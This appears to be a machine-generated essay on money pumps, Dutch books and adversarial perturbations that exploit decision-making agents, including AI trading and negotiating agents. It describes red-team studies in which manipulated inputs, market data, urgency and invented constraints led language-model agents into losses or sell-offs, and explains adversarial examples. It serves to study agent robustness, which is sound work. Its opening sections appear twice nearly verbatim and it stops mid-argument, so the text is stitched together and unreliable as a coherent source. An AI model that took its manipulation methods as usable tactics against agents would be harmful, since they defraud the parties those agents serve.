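# Exploiting agents whose choices flip under small, adversarially chosen changes to their inputs

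## What is an exploitable agent, and what counts as a small perturbation?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that together leave the agent with less than it could have kept. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps since the 1950s to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. In the standard story, the exploiter only decides which trades to offer and in what order. Machine learning researchers study a different opponent, who leaves the task alone and makes small changes to a system's input, such as adding faint noise to an image, until the output changes. A program that buys, sells or negotiates can face an opponent who is able to do both.

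### Preferences, pumps and bets

An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. It prefers tea to coffee if it considers tea more choice-worthy. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or considers them equally good. Transitivity means that if the agent considers tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, it also considers tea at least as good as water.

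A utility function u can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). The function gives each option a number, such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. For gambles, the usual rule is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Choices are coherent if a single utility function could produce them.

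Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its choices are incoherent because a utility function for them would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) larger than itself. If the agent starts with A and pays an exploiter $1 for each swap to something it prefers, it will swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then has A again and $3 less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the exploiter can repeat the cycle, and ten cycles cost the agent $30.

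The $1 price relies on an assumption that Gustafsson (2022) makes explicit in *Money-Pump Arguments*: anyone who strictly prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to get the option they prefer. The margin is how much the agent's evaluation favours the chosen option over the rejected one. The pump above needs this margin to be worth more than $1 at each of the three swaps.

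A person can have understandable reasons for preferences that cycle like this. In the earliest example, which Gustafsson credits to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, a new professor is choosing among three posts. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, because each time the higher rank matters more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay matters more to him than the difference in rank. A dean who charges him $20 for each change of contract takes $60 from him by the time he is back at his original contract.

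The professor's three payments form what decision theorists call a dominated sequence of choices. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) uses the term for a sequence that yields a worse outcome, whatever happens, than another available sequence. Declining all three swaps would have left him with the same contract and $60 more. Someone who buys a losing lottery ticket also loses money, but the ticket might have won, so the purchase was not a dominated choice.

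Gustafsson also puts a condition on the exploiter, who must not rely on knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks. Losing to a better-informed opponent need not be a sign of irrational preferences. (The agent may also see the whole series coming and refuse to start, or fix on a plan and stick to it; whether either really protects it is a separate dispute.)

The counterpart of the money pump for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets at an agent's own stated odds that loses it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells it both, the agent pays $1.15 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses 15 cents whether or not it rains. This happens because 0.60 and 0.55 add up to more than 1, which the probabilities of rain and no rain cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia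 of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows case by case that betting odds which break the axioms of probability always allow some set of bets with a guaranteed loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny separately proved the converse in 1955, that odds which obey the axioms allow no such set, at least if the number of bets is finite. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called stated probabilities coherent when they are safe from Dutch books.

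An agent's exploitability is the largest loss that a stated class of adversaries can impose on it. To measure it, we have to specify the adversaries, because an incoherent agent doesn't necessarily lose anything. It may never meet a clever bookmaker, or it may refuse to bet. A bookmaker who got the direction of the bets wrong would give it a sure gain.

### An adversary who also controls the input

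Real agents respond to descriptions of options, whereas everything so far treats their preferences as facts about the options themselves. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model this with a choice function that takes a set of alternatives and a frame, and returns the alternative the agent picks. The frame is observable information, such as the order of a list, that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice.

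In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) wrote that rational choice requires preferences not to reverse when the frame changes. This requirement is called invariance. They compared frames to viewpoints, because a change of perspective can reverse which of two objects looks bigger. Their *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reports that people obey invariance when they can easily see that it applies, and often violate it otherwise.

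A perturbation is a small change to the agent's input that doesn't change the options themselves. A flip is a reversal of the agent's choice caused by a perturbation. Suppose a booking program scores one hotel at 7.0 and another at 6.8, a margin of 0.2. If someone rewords the higher-scoring hotel's listing without changing any facts, and the program's score for that hotel drops by 0.3, the choice flips. The same rewording would not flip the choice if the margin were 2.0.

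The perturbation budget, written as ε, limits how much the adversary may change. In image recognition, it limits the distance D between the original input x and the altered input x′, so that D(x, x′) ≤ ε. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget can also limit the effect of the change, meaning the largest shift in perceived value that the adversary can cause. For a program that scores text, the first kind of budget might allow changes to at most five words, and the second might allow the score to shift by at most 0.3 points. If the program's scores vary widely with wording, even a strict word limit allows large changes in score.

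*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives practical reasons for requiring the change to be small, among them that a small change is more likely to escape notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives a more basic reason. A budget rests on the assumption that small changes do not alter the true class of the input, as when a cat with slightly different pixels is still a cat. Where people can check directly that the class is unchanged, they don't need a budget. Carlini and colleagues mention malicious software as such a case, since the attacker may rewrite as much of the program as he likes, provided that it still does its damage. I think most trading problems are closer to the software case, because the edit must preserve the option, and a long rewording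 can do so while a one-digit edit to a price changes the option itself.

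## What is an exploitable agent, and what counts as a small perturbation?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that together leave the agent with less than it could have kept. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps since the 1950s to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. In the standard account, the exploiter can only choose which trades to offer and in what order. Machine learning researchers study an opponent who keeps the task the same but makes small changes to the input, such as adding faint noise to an image, until a system's output changes. A program that buys, sells or negotiates can face an opponent who both chooses the trades and alters the program's inputs.

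### Preferences, pumps and bets

An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm, or a piece of software. It prefers tea to coffee when it judges tea to be more choice-worthy. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity means, for example, that if the agent ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, it ranks tea at least as high as water.

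A utility function u can represent such preferences over a finite set of options. It gives each option a number, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. No such function exists unless the preferences are complete and transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. For gambles, the usual rule is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Choices are coherent if a single utility function could produce them.

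An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A makes incoherent choices. A utility function for it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) larger than itself. An exploiter can profit from this. Suppose the agent starts with A and pays $1 for each swap to an option it prefers. It swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it with A again and $3 less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the exploiter can repeat the cycle, and ten cycles cost the agent $30.

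Charging $1 per swap relies on the assumption that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. Gustafsson (2022) makes this assumption explicit in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The margin is how much the agent's evaluation favours the chosen option over the rejected one, and the pump above works only if the margin is worth more than $1 at each of the three swaps.

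A person can have a sensible reason for each preference in a cycle like this. In the earliest example, which Gustafsson credits to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, a new professor weighs rank against salary. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, because each time he would give up $500 for the higher rank. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more. A dean who charges him $20 per change of contract can collect $60 over three changes that return him to the contract he started with.

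The professor's three payments form a dominated sequence of choices. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use the term for a sequence that yields a worse outcome, come what may, than another available sequence. Declining all three swaps would have left him with the same contract and $60 more. Buying a losing lottery ticket also loses money, but that choice is not dominated by keeping the money, because the ticket might have won.

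Gustafsson also puts a condition on the exploiter, who must not rely on knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks. Losing to a better-informed opponent need not be a sign of irrational preferences. (The agent may also see the whole series coming and refuse to start, or fix on a plan and stick to it; whether either really protects it is a separate dispute.)

For beliefs, the counterpart of the money pump is the Dutch book, a set of bets at an agent's own stated odds that loses it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells it both, the agent pays $1.15 for tickets that will return exactly $1, so it loses 15 cents whether or not it rains. This happens because 0.60 and 0.55 add up to more than 1, while the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up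 to exactly 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, axiom by axiom, why betting odds that break the rules of probability always allow some set of bets with a guaranteed loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that odds that obey the rules allow no such set, given some restrictions on the bets. Stated probabilities are coherent when a single probability distribution could produce them.

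An incoherent agent does not necessarily lose anything. It may never meet a clever bookmaker, or it may refuse to bet. A bookmaker who got the direction of the bets wrong would give it a sure gain. Exploitability therefore depends on the opponent, and is defined as the largest loss that a stated class of adversaries can impose on the agent.

### An adversary who also controls the input

Real agents respond to how options are described. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model this with a choice function that takes a set of alternatives and a frame and returns the alternative the agent picks. The frame includes observable information, such as the order of a list, that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice.

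The principle that a change of frame should not reverse a preference is called invariance. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, wrote that rational choice requires it. They compared a change of frame to a change of viewpoint, which can reverse the apparent relative size of two objects. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, they wrote that people obey invariance when its application is transparent and often violate it otherwise.

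A perturbation is a small change to the agent's input that does not change the options themselves. A flip occurs when a perturbation reverses the agent's choice. Suppose a booking program scores one hotel at 7.0 and another at 6.8, a margin of 0.2. If someone rewords the higher-scoring hotel's listing without changing any facts, and this lowers its score by 0.3, the choice flips. If the margin were 2.0, the same rewording would not change the choice.

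The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the adversary may change. In image recognition, it limits the distance D between the original input x and the altered input x′, so that D(x, x′) ≤ ε. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget can also limit the effect of the change, measured as the largest shift in perceived value that the adversary can cause. For example, a budget for text might allow changes to at most five words, or a shift of at most 0.3 points in the score a program assigns. If the program's scores vary widely with wording, the adversary can shift them by many points even under a tight word limit.

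*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives practical reasons for requiring the change to be small, among them that it should escape detection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives a more basic reason. A budget on the size of the change rests on the assumption that small changes do not alter the true class of the input, so a cat with slightly different pixels is still a cat. In some fields the limit is unnecessary, and the guide mentions malicious software, where the attacker may rewrite the program freely provided that it still does its damage. Choice is probably closer to the software case, because the edit must preserve the option, and a long rewording can do so while a one-digit edit to a price makes it a different option.

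A threat model specifies what the adversary knows, what it may change and by how much. Carlini and colleagues also include its goal. An attack on an image classifier usually aims for a wrong label, while an attack on a trader aims for profit, so flips that earn the adversary nothing do not matter there. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows the system's inner workings completely, because designers cannot count on keeping those secret. This assumption fits poorly with Gustafsson's condition, because such an attacker may know exactly which wording will flip the next choice, and the agent usually will not.

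### Four changes that look alike

When an agent chooses one thing one day and another the next, an observer sees only that the choice changed. The change can have at least four causes, only one of which is a perturbation.

| What changed | Everyday example | What the reversal suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the presentation: wording, order, image noise | A café prints the same two lunches in the opposite order, and a regular customer switches from soup to salad | A flip: the choice turned on something that should not matter |
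| The option itself, slightly | The café puts two lumps of sugar in the coffee instead of one | Perhaps nothing amiss, since this is a different coffee |
| Nothing: the choosing is partly random | A shopper takes one brand of rice on Monday and another on Thursday, from the same shelf at the same prices | Near-indifference, or inattention |
| The agent's information, which is now false | A dealer winds back the odometer of a used car | Deception; the buyer's preferences may be perfectly stable |

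Gustafsson's sugar-lump example shows why a slight change to an option deserves its own row. His coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The difference between one lump and three is noticeable, and there the drinker prefers the sweeter cup. The preferences therefore form a cycle, with one lump preferred to two, two to three, and three to one. Each step changes the amount of sugar in the cup, so the options are different drinks rather than different descriptions of the same drink.

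An agent whose choice flips when a menu is reordered could always reply that "soup, listed first" and "soup, listed second" are different options, and that it likes only one of them. Gustafsson discusses this kind of reply and points out that if anything may count as a difference, no series of choices could ever be irrational. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. By that test, the soup's position on the menu does not make the outcomes different. Serving a drink in a paper cup instead of a glass probably does, because a person can reasonably care about it. The test seems right, but it means that no distance measure can settle by itself what counts as a perturbation, since someone has to judge what it is reasonable to care about.

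Random choice is the easiest of the four to mistake for a flip. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market, and altered how one firm's model saw its rival's prices. They scored each market on a profit index, where 0 is the profit level under ordinary competition and 1 is the level under a joint monopoly. With Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, the index was −1.75 without interference and −0.42 when the rival's prices were spelled out in words. But the index was −1.45 in a "reordered" condition that happened to match the default order exactly, so nothing had changed. With five runs per condition, that difference would have been statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.028, uncorrected for the many comparisons). The effect of spelling out the prices is over four times as large, so it is probably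 not just noise, but a smaller effect could easily have been.

An adversary also differs from random noise because it searches for an input that makes the system fail, and it needs only one. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

False information is a more ordinary kind of attack. In one test in *TradeTrap* (2025), manipulated market data led an AI trading agent to sell off its portfolio. Selling may well have been the right response to the market the data described, so the sale is weak evidence about whether the agent's preferences are stable. Information can be hard to separate from presentation. Lee and Park also inserted the sentence "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand" into the model's input. They class it as presentation because demand in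 their simulation was fixed and the prompt already specified it. In a real market, where demand changes, the same sentence would be information, whether true or false. They acknowledge that some of their number formats also change the information, since rounding a price to one decimal place removes some and showing four places can add some.

Opponents who want money have no reason to respect these boundaries. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), a study of negotiation and other strategic games, describes an opponent optimised for profit that steered AI agents with urgency, talk of protocol and plausible-sounding constraints. Some agents accepted outcomes with negative value when they could plainly have had zero or better. Urgency doesn't change the agent's options, whereas an invented constraint is false information, so when an opponent uses both, it is hard to tell which one caused the loss.

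Three questions arise about an adversary confined to true perturbations. The first is whether flips produce sure losses. An agent may lose very little from a single flip if it ends up in a hotel it likes almost as well. Elga and Gustafsson trace the idea that preference reversals can lead to money pumps back at least to Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, but the reversals in Elga and Gustafsson's own argument come from learning something new, and a perturbation gives the agent no new information. The second question is whether competition removes flips. If agents that flip lose money to agents that do not, markets might come to favour perturbation-robust preferences, which are preferences that produce choices that do not flip under any perturbation within the budget. The third is whether adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that an adversary has chosen to make it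 fail, gives the model stable preferences or only resistance to the particular changes it met in training.

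## How does control over small perturbations produce a sure loss?

An agent usually loses little from a single flip, because a small shift in its evaluation can reverse only choices between options it values almost equally. The losses add up when an adversary can shift the evaluation one way, charge the agent for a swap, then shift it the other way and charge again to undo the swap.

### A pump with two goods

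Suppose an agent owns good A, and good B is worth d dollars more to it. An adversary owns B and controls the descriptions of both goods. By changing the descriptions, the adversary can raise or lower the perceived difference in value by at most ε dollars, where ε is the perturbation budget. The agent accepts a swap whenever the perceived gain exceeds the fee.

The adversary first makes B look as attractive as the budget allows. B then seems worth d + ε more than A, so the agent will pay any fee below d + ε to swap A for B. Next, the adversary makes B look as unattractive as possible. A then seems worth ε − d more than B, so the agent will pay any fee below ε − d to get A back. The two fees add up to just under (d + ε) + (ε − d) = 2ε. Since d cancels, the true difference between the goods has no effect on the cost of a cycle.

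Here is the arithmetic for ε = $0.50, with the adversary always leaving the agent one cent of perceived gain.

| | B worth $0.20 more than A | B worth $2.00 more than A |
|---|---|---|
| B's perceived advantage when the agent buys it | $0.70 | $2.50 |
| Agent pays for B | $0.69 | $2.49 |
| B's perceived advantage when the agent gives it up | −$0.30 | $1.50 |
| Agent pays to get A back | $0.29 | −$1.51 (the adversary pays) |
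| Net cost to the agent | $0.98 | $0.98 |

When B is worth $2 more than A, B looks better than A even at its least attractive, so the agent will not pay to swap back. The adversary has to pay the agent to make that swap, and can afford to because it sold B for $2.49.

A wide margin between two goods therefore doesn't protect the agent from an adversary who can both charge and pay. In the right-hand column, the altered descriptions make the agent choose A plus $1.51 over B, which it would otherwise refuse to do, though it never prefers A alone to B. Because money comes in small amounts, an adversary can make almost any lopsided choice close by adding enough money to one side. An adversary who can only charge fees needs ε to be larger than d.

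The agent overpays by 49 cents on each swap, judged by its own unperturbed values. In the left-hand column, it pays 69 cents for an improvement worth 20 cents, then 29 cents for a change that makes it 20 cents worse off. It ends up with A again and 98 cents less. Declining both offers would have left it with A and the 98 cents, whichever description of B was more accurate, so the two acceptances form a dominated sequence. The purchase of B alone would not establish a loss, because the flattering description might have been the more accurate one.

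The classic money pump needs at least three goods. Most theorists hold that, by definition, nobody prefers A to B and B to A at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. Two goods are enough here because the agent makes the two choices under different descriptions.

The budget need not be symmetrical either. If the adversary could make B look up to 50 cents better but never worse, it could sell B for just under d + $0.50 and buy it back for just over d, making just under 50 cents. In general, each cycle costs the agent just under the gap between the highest and lowest differences in value that the adversary can make it perceive.

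### What the argument takes for granted

The agent in this example judges each offer without regard to its earlier trades. Money-pump arguments usually rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes this to mean that the agent has no memory, and objects that this assumption is very restrictive. The two-good pump needs a slightly weaker assumption, since the agent may remember every trade as long as it treats the past as irrelevant to its next choice. An agent that refused to buy back what it had just sold would avoid the loss.

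The agent also does not look ahead. Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard money pump, but he argues that other versions exploit agents who look ahead. Foresight is harder to use against perturbations, because the agent would have to predict how it will respond to a description it has not yet seen.

The pump also works as described only if repetition is free. If finding the right wording and exchanging the goods costs the adversary c dollars per cycle, the adversary profits only when 2ε is greater than c. With a budget of 50 cents, even a perfectly priced cycle is not worth running if it costs the adversary $1.

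The argument also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent however many it has already lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the classic pump assumes only that some non-zero payment remains worthwhile after any number of trades. But the loss grows by 2ε with every cycle only if the acceptable payment stays the same. Suppose instead that the agent became more careful as it grew poorer, so that the first cycle cost it $1 and each later cycle cost half as much as the one before. Its total loss would then stay below $2 however long the trading went on.

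Payments also have a smallest size. The post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that arbitrarily small payments, and lotteries with arbitrarily small probabilities, need not exist. An agent whose cyclic preferences are weaker than the smallest possible payment would go round the cycle any number of times and lose nothing. Similarly, the adversary cannot profit from the two-good pump if prices come in whole cents and ε is half a cent or less. The post says this limit probably has no practical implications, which seems right for cyclic preferences. It may matter slightly more for perturbations, since a developer could try to reduce ε until the remaining shifts were too small to charge for.

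Finally, the adversary must be able to take back either good and must know the agent's evaluation well enough to price each offer. A restaurant can use a flattering menu to overcharge for a dish, but it cannot buy the dish back after the diner has eaten it, so the diner loses at most ε, and only by the diner's unperturbed evaluation. If the adversary overestimates what the agent will pay, the agent refuses the offer, and if it underestimates, it gives up some profit. The agent can shrink that profit by trading only when it perceives some minimum gain, but it will then refuse some good trades too.

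### Random noise and chosen noise

An unstable agent can lose money even if nobody controls the perturbations. Suppose A and B are equally valuable, and at each offer the perceived difference between them falls at random anywhere between −ε and ε, with every value equally likely. A trader who can neither see nor influence that difference offers to swap whichever good the agent holds for the other, always at the same fee f. The agent accepts if the perceived gain is above f, which happens with probability (ε − f)/2ε. The trader's average income per offer is

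f(ε − f)/2ε,

which is highest at f = ε/2. At that fee, the agent accepts one offer in four, and the trader earns ε/8 per offer. With ε = $0.50, the fee is 25 cents and the average income is 6.25 cents.

A better-informed trader might be able to read the perceived difference before naming a fee. The difference would favour a swap half the time, by ε/2 on average, and the trader could charge almost all of it, earning nearly ε/4, or 12.5 cents, per offer. An adversary who sets the difference earns nearly ε, or 50 cents, on every offer. In this example, the adversary earns about four times as much as a trader with perfect information and eight times as much as one who charges a well-chosen fixed fee.

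A trader who cannot control the perturbations can partly make up for this by making more offers. If the trader charged 0.9ε, the agent would accept only one offer in 20, but each completed trade would cost the agent almost as much as a trade with the adversary. If offers are free and unlimited, random noise eventually leads to losses of the same size, and control mainly makes them happen sooner. Control matters much more when the agent sees only a few offers.

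Even so, the comparison overstates the effect of random noise, because it assumes that noise can shift the evaluation as far as an adversary can. If both can change each part of the input by the same small amount, random noise will usually shift the evaluation far less.

### How tiny input changes become a large shift in value

Consider a program that values a good from its photograph. It takes the brightness of each of n pixels, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose an adversary may change each pixel's brightness by at most η, which is a budget on the input, whereas ε is a budget on the effect. To raise the score as much as possible, the adversary brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and it rises by

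η(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the direction of each change is random, the pushes mostly cancel. The typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is then

η√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

or η times the Euclidean length of the list of weights.

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each with a weight of half a cent, and η is 0.01. Changing one pixel by η shifts the score by only 0.005 cents, but an adversary who coordinates changes to all 10,000 can shift it by 50 cents. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by half a cent, 100 times less. The 50-cent shift is the ε of the earlier examples if the adversary can alter only one of the two photographs. If it can raise one good's score and lower the other's, ε doubles to $1.

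With equal weights, the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, and unequal weights make it smaller. If 100 of the 10,000 pixels had equal weights and the rest had none, the ratio would be 10. If a single pixel had all the weight, a coordinated change would have no advantage over a random one of the same size.

This greatly changes the earlier comparison. A trader who relied on the half-cent random shifts and charged the best fixed fee would earn less than a tenth of a cent per offer. The adversary would still earn nearly 50 cents, almost 600 times as much.

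The reasoning about weights comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a model to give a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to neural networks being too linear, rather than to extreme non-linearity, as others had speculated. They argued that many tiny changes to the input could therefore add up to one large change in the output. As the number of inputs grows, the limit on the change to each one stays the same, but the largest possible effect on the output can grow in proportion to that number.

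Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after they shifted every pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the weights. The change is visible, but they note that people can still read the digits easily. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network for classifying photographs, gave to an example image by shifting each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

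Their experiments also showed that random noise has little in common with adversarial noise. Without special training, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. After they trained it on digits with each pixel's brightness randomly raised or lowered, it still misclassified 86.2%. Random noise is on average unrelated to any particular set of weights, so it often barely affects the output, and training on it exposes the network to few harmful changes.

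*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation's central assumption. Many neural networks divide their input space into regions and behave linearly within each one. If the explanation were correct, an ordinary image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones. The path between them was also significantly less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption.

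That is good evidence against the linear explanation for deep networks, so the theory is mainly of historical interest here. The sums above are still exact for any linear score. The two-good pump does not depend on them, because it works on any evaluation that an adversary can shift by ε, whatever makes the shift possible.

### Stability and coherence are independent

An agent can also lose money to a classic pump without ever flipping. One formula covers both kinds of loss. Take any series of k swaps that returns an agent to the good it started with. On each swap, the agent pays less than its unperturbed gain plus ε, so its total loss is less than

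G + kε,

where G is the sum of its unperturbed gains around the cycle. If the agent is coherent, each good has a fixed value. The gains and losses then cancel and G is zero, which leaves only kε (for two swaps, the 2ε from before). An agent that no perturbation can affect has an ε of zero, and can lose only G. The size of G places no restriction on ε, or the other way round.

Four agents illustrate the combinations. In each case, ε is 50 cents and every swap costs a fixed fee of 10 cents.

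| | Some choices flip | No choice flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent on unperturbed inputs** | Values B at 20 cents more than A. Perturbations make it pay for swaps in both directions, so it loses 20 cents per two-swap cycle. | Values B at $5 more than A. It pays 10 cents to move from A to B and refuses to move back, so nobody can pump it. |
| **Cyclic on unperturbed inputs** | Prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 20 cents. It loses 30 cents per three-swap cycle without any perturbation, and perturbations can also make it pay to go round the other way. | Has the same cycle, but with margins of $5. It loses 30 cents per three-swap cycle, and perturbations make no difference. |

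The cyclic agent with $5 margins is consistent in that it gives the same answer to the same question under every description within the budget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls such preferences "stable but intransitive". Its example is Jay, whose preferences among three jobs cycle because he weighs interest against pay, much as the professor weighed rank against salary.

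Rewording the job descriptions and checking whether Jay changes his mind about any pair might not reveal that his choices form a cycle. Checking for cycles among the unperturbed choices of the coherent agent with the 20-cent margin would not reveal that small changes to its inputs can flip its choices. Passing only one of these tests is therefore little evidence that an agent is safe to trade with.

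The right-hand column depends on the fee being fixed. If an adversary could charge $5.20 for the swap from A to B, even the coherent agent with the $5 margin would flip, since it would refuse at its unperturbed values and accept when B seemed worth $5.50 more than A. When the adversary can set any price, an agent is completely stable only if perturbations cannot shift its evaluation.

### Differences too small to notice

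Economists and philosophers worried about small steps well before anyone attacked an image classifier. In their examples, such as Gustafsson's lumps of sugar, the options do differ, but by too little for the agent to notice.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes his example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, starting with one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube each time. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. Luce called preferences with this structure semiorders. Scott and Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, a preference is a semiorder exactly when there is a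 utility function u and a threshold δ such that the agent prefers x to y if and only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ.

A drinker who accepts free swaps between cups that taste the same to him can go from the first cup to the last in 400 swaps, and might then pay $1 to have the first cup back. But this money pump is weak because indifference gives him no reason to either accept or refuse a free swap.

In 2010, Gustafsson proposed a way round this, in which every swap gives the agent something it strictly prefers. Mongin (2012) sets out and criticises the construction in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. The coffee version needs three cups, a, b and c. The drinker is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, but prefers a to c. A roulette wheel has red, blue and green areas, and each of three tickets gives its holder a cup that depends on which colour comes up.

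| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

The drinker is indifferent between tickets 1 and 2 if the wheel stops on red or blue, but prefers ticket 2 if it stops on green, because he gets a instead of c. Ticket 2 is therefore better. By the same reasoning, ticket 3 is better than ticket 2, and ticket 1 is better than ticket 3. The drinker's indifferences have become a cycle of strict preferences, so an adversary can charge him for every exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Schumm's 1987 example of a similar cycle without gambling. It involves three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. In every comparison between two boxes, two of the colours are equally attractive, so the preference depends on the third.

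Mongin raises two objections to the tickets. First, the drinker might believe that the wheel cannot stop on red, in which case ticket 1 is no longer better than ticket 3 and the cycle disappears. The second, deeper objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. Mongin imagines a rock climber choosing among three mountains for next year without knowing how fit he will be. If he is very fit, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if he is unfit, they will be equally horrendous. He would care which one he climbed only at middling fitness, and even then he could tell two apart only if they differed enough. If his fitness decides what each ticket pays, no arrangement of tickets produces a cycle. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope. His objections do not affect the two-good pump, which involves no chance events.

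In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined small steps with much higher stakes. A man wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week, he may advance the dial by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Before deciding, he may try out all the settings. Each advance seems to earn him $10,000 for no extra pain, but after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all up to return to 0. He would have done better to stop after the first week, with $10,000 and no discomfort he could feel.

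The self-torturer prefers every setting to the one below it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. His preferences never flip, and nobody deceives him or alters how the settings feel. In the table of four agents, he belongs with the cyclic agent whose choices perturbations cannot change.

The pixel example also turns many tiny differences into a large one, but for nearly the opposite reason. The self-torturer goes wrong because he notices none of the 1,000 small increases in current when he chooses them, so they accumulate over the years, whereas the program that values photographs responds to all 10,000 small changes in brightness at once. Making the program ignore small changes would help against perturbations, but could also leave it unable to detect a good gradually getting worse.

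## Is the loss a fault in the agent's preferences, or only in its information?

A loss counts against an agent's preferences only if ignorance did not cause it, so Gustafsson bars the exploiter from knowing more than the agent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, also require that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. An adversary who secretly rewords a hotel listing seems to break the rule against knowing more than the agent.

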